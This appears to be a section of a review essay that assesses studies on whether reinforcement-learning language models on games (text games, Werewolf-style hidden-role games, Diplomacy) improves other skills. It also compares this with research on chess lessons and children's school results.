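In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text versions of games, including mazes, arcade games and dungeon exploration, for 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. They trained two more copies with the same settings, one on 100 hard mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. They then tested all the models on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, which covers algebra, graphs, geometry and some games.

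The untrained model got 56.0% right, the code-trained model 59.0%, the mathematics-trained model 62.3% and the game-trained model 63.5%. The game-trained model led the mathematics-trained one by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts only for the choice of problems and the variation between answers. Each kind of training was run only once, so a second set of runs could easily reverse the order.

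The lead also depends on the scoring. The mathematics-trained model scored higher when answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000. It also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts, 74.7% compared with 74.2%. Training on games seems to have worked about as well as training on mathematics here, but not reliably better.

Even this comparison wasn't quite equal, because the games gave the model more variety to learn from. They generated new situations, while the mathematics run reused the same 100 problems. If that run also lasted 100 updates, each problem came up about 32 times. A larger set of mathematics problems might have helped more.

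On tests further from puzzles, game training made no clear difference:

| Test | Before | After game training | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 63.5% | +7.4 (+6.6 to +8.3) |
| MathArena, competition mathematics | 78.6% | 78.4% | −0.1 (−2.5 to +2.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 9.6% | 7.2% | −2.4 (−4.8 to 0.0) |
| SWE-bench Pro, software repair | 8.0% | 8.9% | +0.9 (−1.6 to +3.3) |

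Shorter answers may explain much of the gain on Reasoning Gym. The share of the model's answers that hit the length limit fell from 22.6% before training to 6.5% afterwards, a drop of 16 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 7.4 points. If slightly under half of the answers that no longer hit the limit were correct, they would account for the whole gain. The gain disappeared on MathArena, which allowed answers twice as long. This fits the explanation, but the problems were also different.

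Training on mathematics and code also shortened answers, so shorter answers don't explain why the three kinds of training gave different results. Retesting all the models with a much higher length limit would show how much of the gain remains when hardly any answers get cut off.

Other results are also mixed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that Hu et al. earlier found gains on planning problems and a simulated shopping task after training on Sokoban or Tetris. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers also still disagree about how much training on mathematics helps with other subjects.

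### Hidden-role games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on three conversational games similar to Werewolf improves social skills. They trained Qwen3 models first to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won, and then on the results of about 52,000 games against Gemma-3-27B.

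On the three training games, the 4B model's win rate against Gemma rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after reinforcement learning. On three other hidden-role games, its win rate rose from 39% to 40% and then to 54%. The 1.7B and 32B models also improved, but reinforcement learning added only 4 and 7 points, respectively, to their win rates on the other games.

The gains on new games were unstable. When the researchers repeated the main training run, the win rate on those games reached 51.4% after 60 updates and then fell to 38.1% after 180, about the same as the untrained model's. The repeated run still reached 81.4% on the training games, about the same as the main run, so the drop could not be detected from the training games alone.

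The model's improvement at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, but its improvement at staying hidden seems to have been specific to Gemma. The researchers also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. In the majority role, where players try to find the hidden team, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against Qwen from 40.8% to 57.2%. In the hidden role, its win rate against Qwen stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma.

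He and colleagues also rated the models on 17 social games. The ratings rose mainly because of the hidden-role games. Performance did not change significantly in bluffing games, simple matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, or games of social strategy. Even so, the 1.7B model's overall rating rose from 922 to 1056, almost level with GPT-4o's 1066. A model that small is almost certainly much weaker than GPT-4o at most other tasks, so after this training a similar rating no longer implies similar general ability.

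The study found that training on games helped much more than written strategy advice. It didn't test an equal amount of training on ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show whether games teach social skills better than other kinds of practice.

### From Diplomacy to customer support

Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that after training on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, the large open model Qwen3-235B did over 10% better on other games, such as the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It also improved outside games, on Tau2, a test of customer-support conversations, and AssetOpsBench, an IBM test of industrial maintenance. Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy rewards keeping track of a changing situation and communicating well, which customer support also requires.

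That is plausible, but the article's text gives no figures for the two gains outside games and describes no comparison with other training. It says the model improved on "certain benchmarks" but not how many the company tried. The company, Good Start Labs, also has an interest in the result. Duffy runs it, and Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) announced it as a new business that would produce game training data for AI labs.

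The model card for Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* appears to describe the same experiment. The model played France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast for 3,184 games over 95 hours. The run stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates. During training, the model's average number of supply centres, the territories that decide the game, rose from 3.9 to 4.9. France starts with three and needs 18 to win, so the model improved but was still far from mastering the game.

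Besides success in the game, the reward included a small bonus for each message sent during movement phases and a penalty for malformed tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other software. Tau2's customer-support tasks also require tool calls, for example to look up an order, so the gain on Tau2 could come mostly from fewer malformed tool calls rather than from diplomacy.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Good Start Labs, examines two Diplomacy training runs, only one of which improved the model's play. The researchers put the training cost at about $30,000. They found that habits encouraged by the reward spread to similar actions that earned nothing, so training can spread useless behaviour as well as useful skills. When they added some of their findings to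 an untrained agent's instructions, its game score rose by 14.2%, which suggests that some of the improvement was available without training.

Companies that want a better support agent also need to know whether training on Diplomacy works better than training on customer support itself. *Corecraft* reports a 7.4% gain on the retail part of the same customer-support benchmark after training another model, GLM 4.6, in a simulated support department. The two experiments can't settle the question because they used different models. A fair test would be to train copies of one model on each task, at equal cost and with the same penalty for malformed tool calls.

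Duffy also reports that Arcee, an American AI company, uses the Diplomacy software to train its Trinity models. Such training weakens Google's argument that nobody built language models for any particular game.

### Chess lessons and school results

Researchers have asked the same question about children. *Your move* reports that Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies of chess instruction, covering 2,788 pupils who learned chess and 2,433 who didn't. The overall effect was 0.34 standard deviations, so the average chess pupil did better than about 63% of the comparison group. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* gives the effects as 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy.

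Almost none of those studies had an active control group, whose members take up some other new activity instead of carrying on as usual. Most pupils are enthusiastic about chess, and *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* suggests that this may increase their motivation at school. Another enjoyable activity might then help just as much. The 2022 review *Cognitive Training* found that music lessons, video games and memory training have close to zero effect on unrelated skills when compared with an active control group. The few such studies of chess also suggest no effect, but there are not enough of them for a firm estimate.

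This evidence is only loosely relevant to language models. Even if better studies confirm that chess doesn't improve children's mathematics, games might still improve a model's. A model can play tens of thousands of games in a day. It also writes out its reasoning in the same way for a poker hand and an algebra problem, so a change in how it reasons about one could easily affect the other. And a base model has more to gain than a schoolchild from any practice at giving complete answers.

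Studies of language models also need an active control group. Practice at finishing an answer in the right format is a likely explanation for a model's gains, though enthusiasm isn't. Researchers could train a copy of the model for the same number of updates on a task that requires complete, correctly formatted answers but no strategy, such as sorting long lists. If this copy improved at mathematics as much as the game-trained copy, strategy wouldn't be the reason for the gain.
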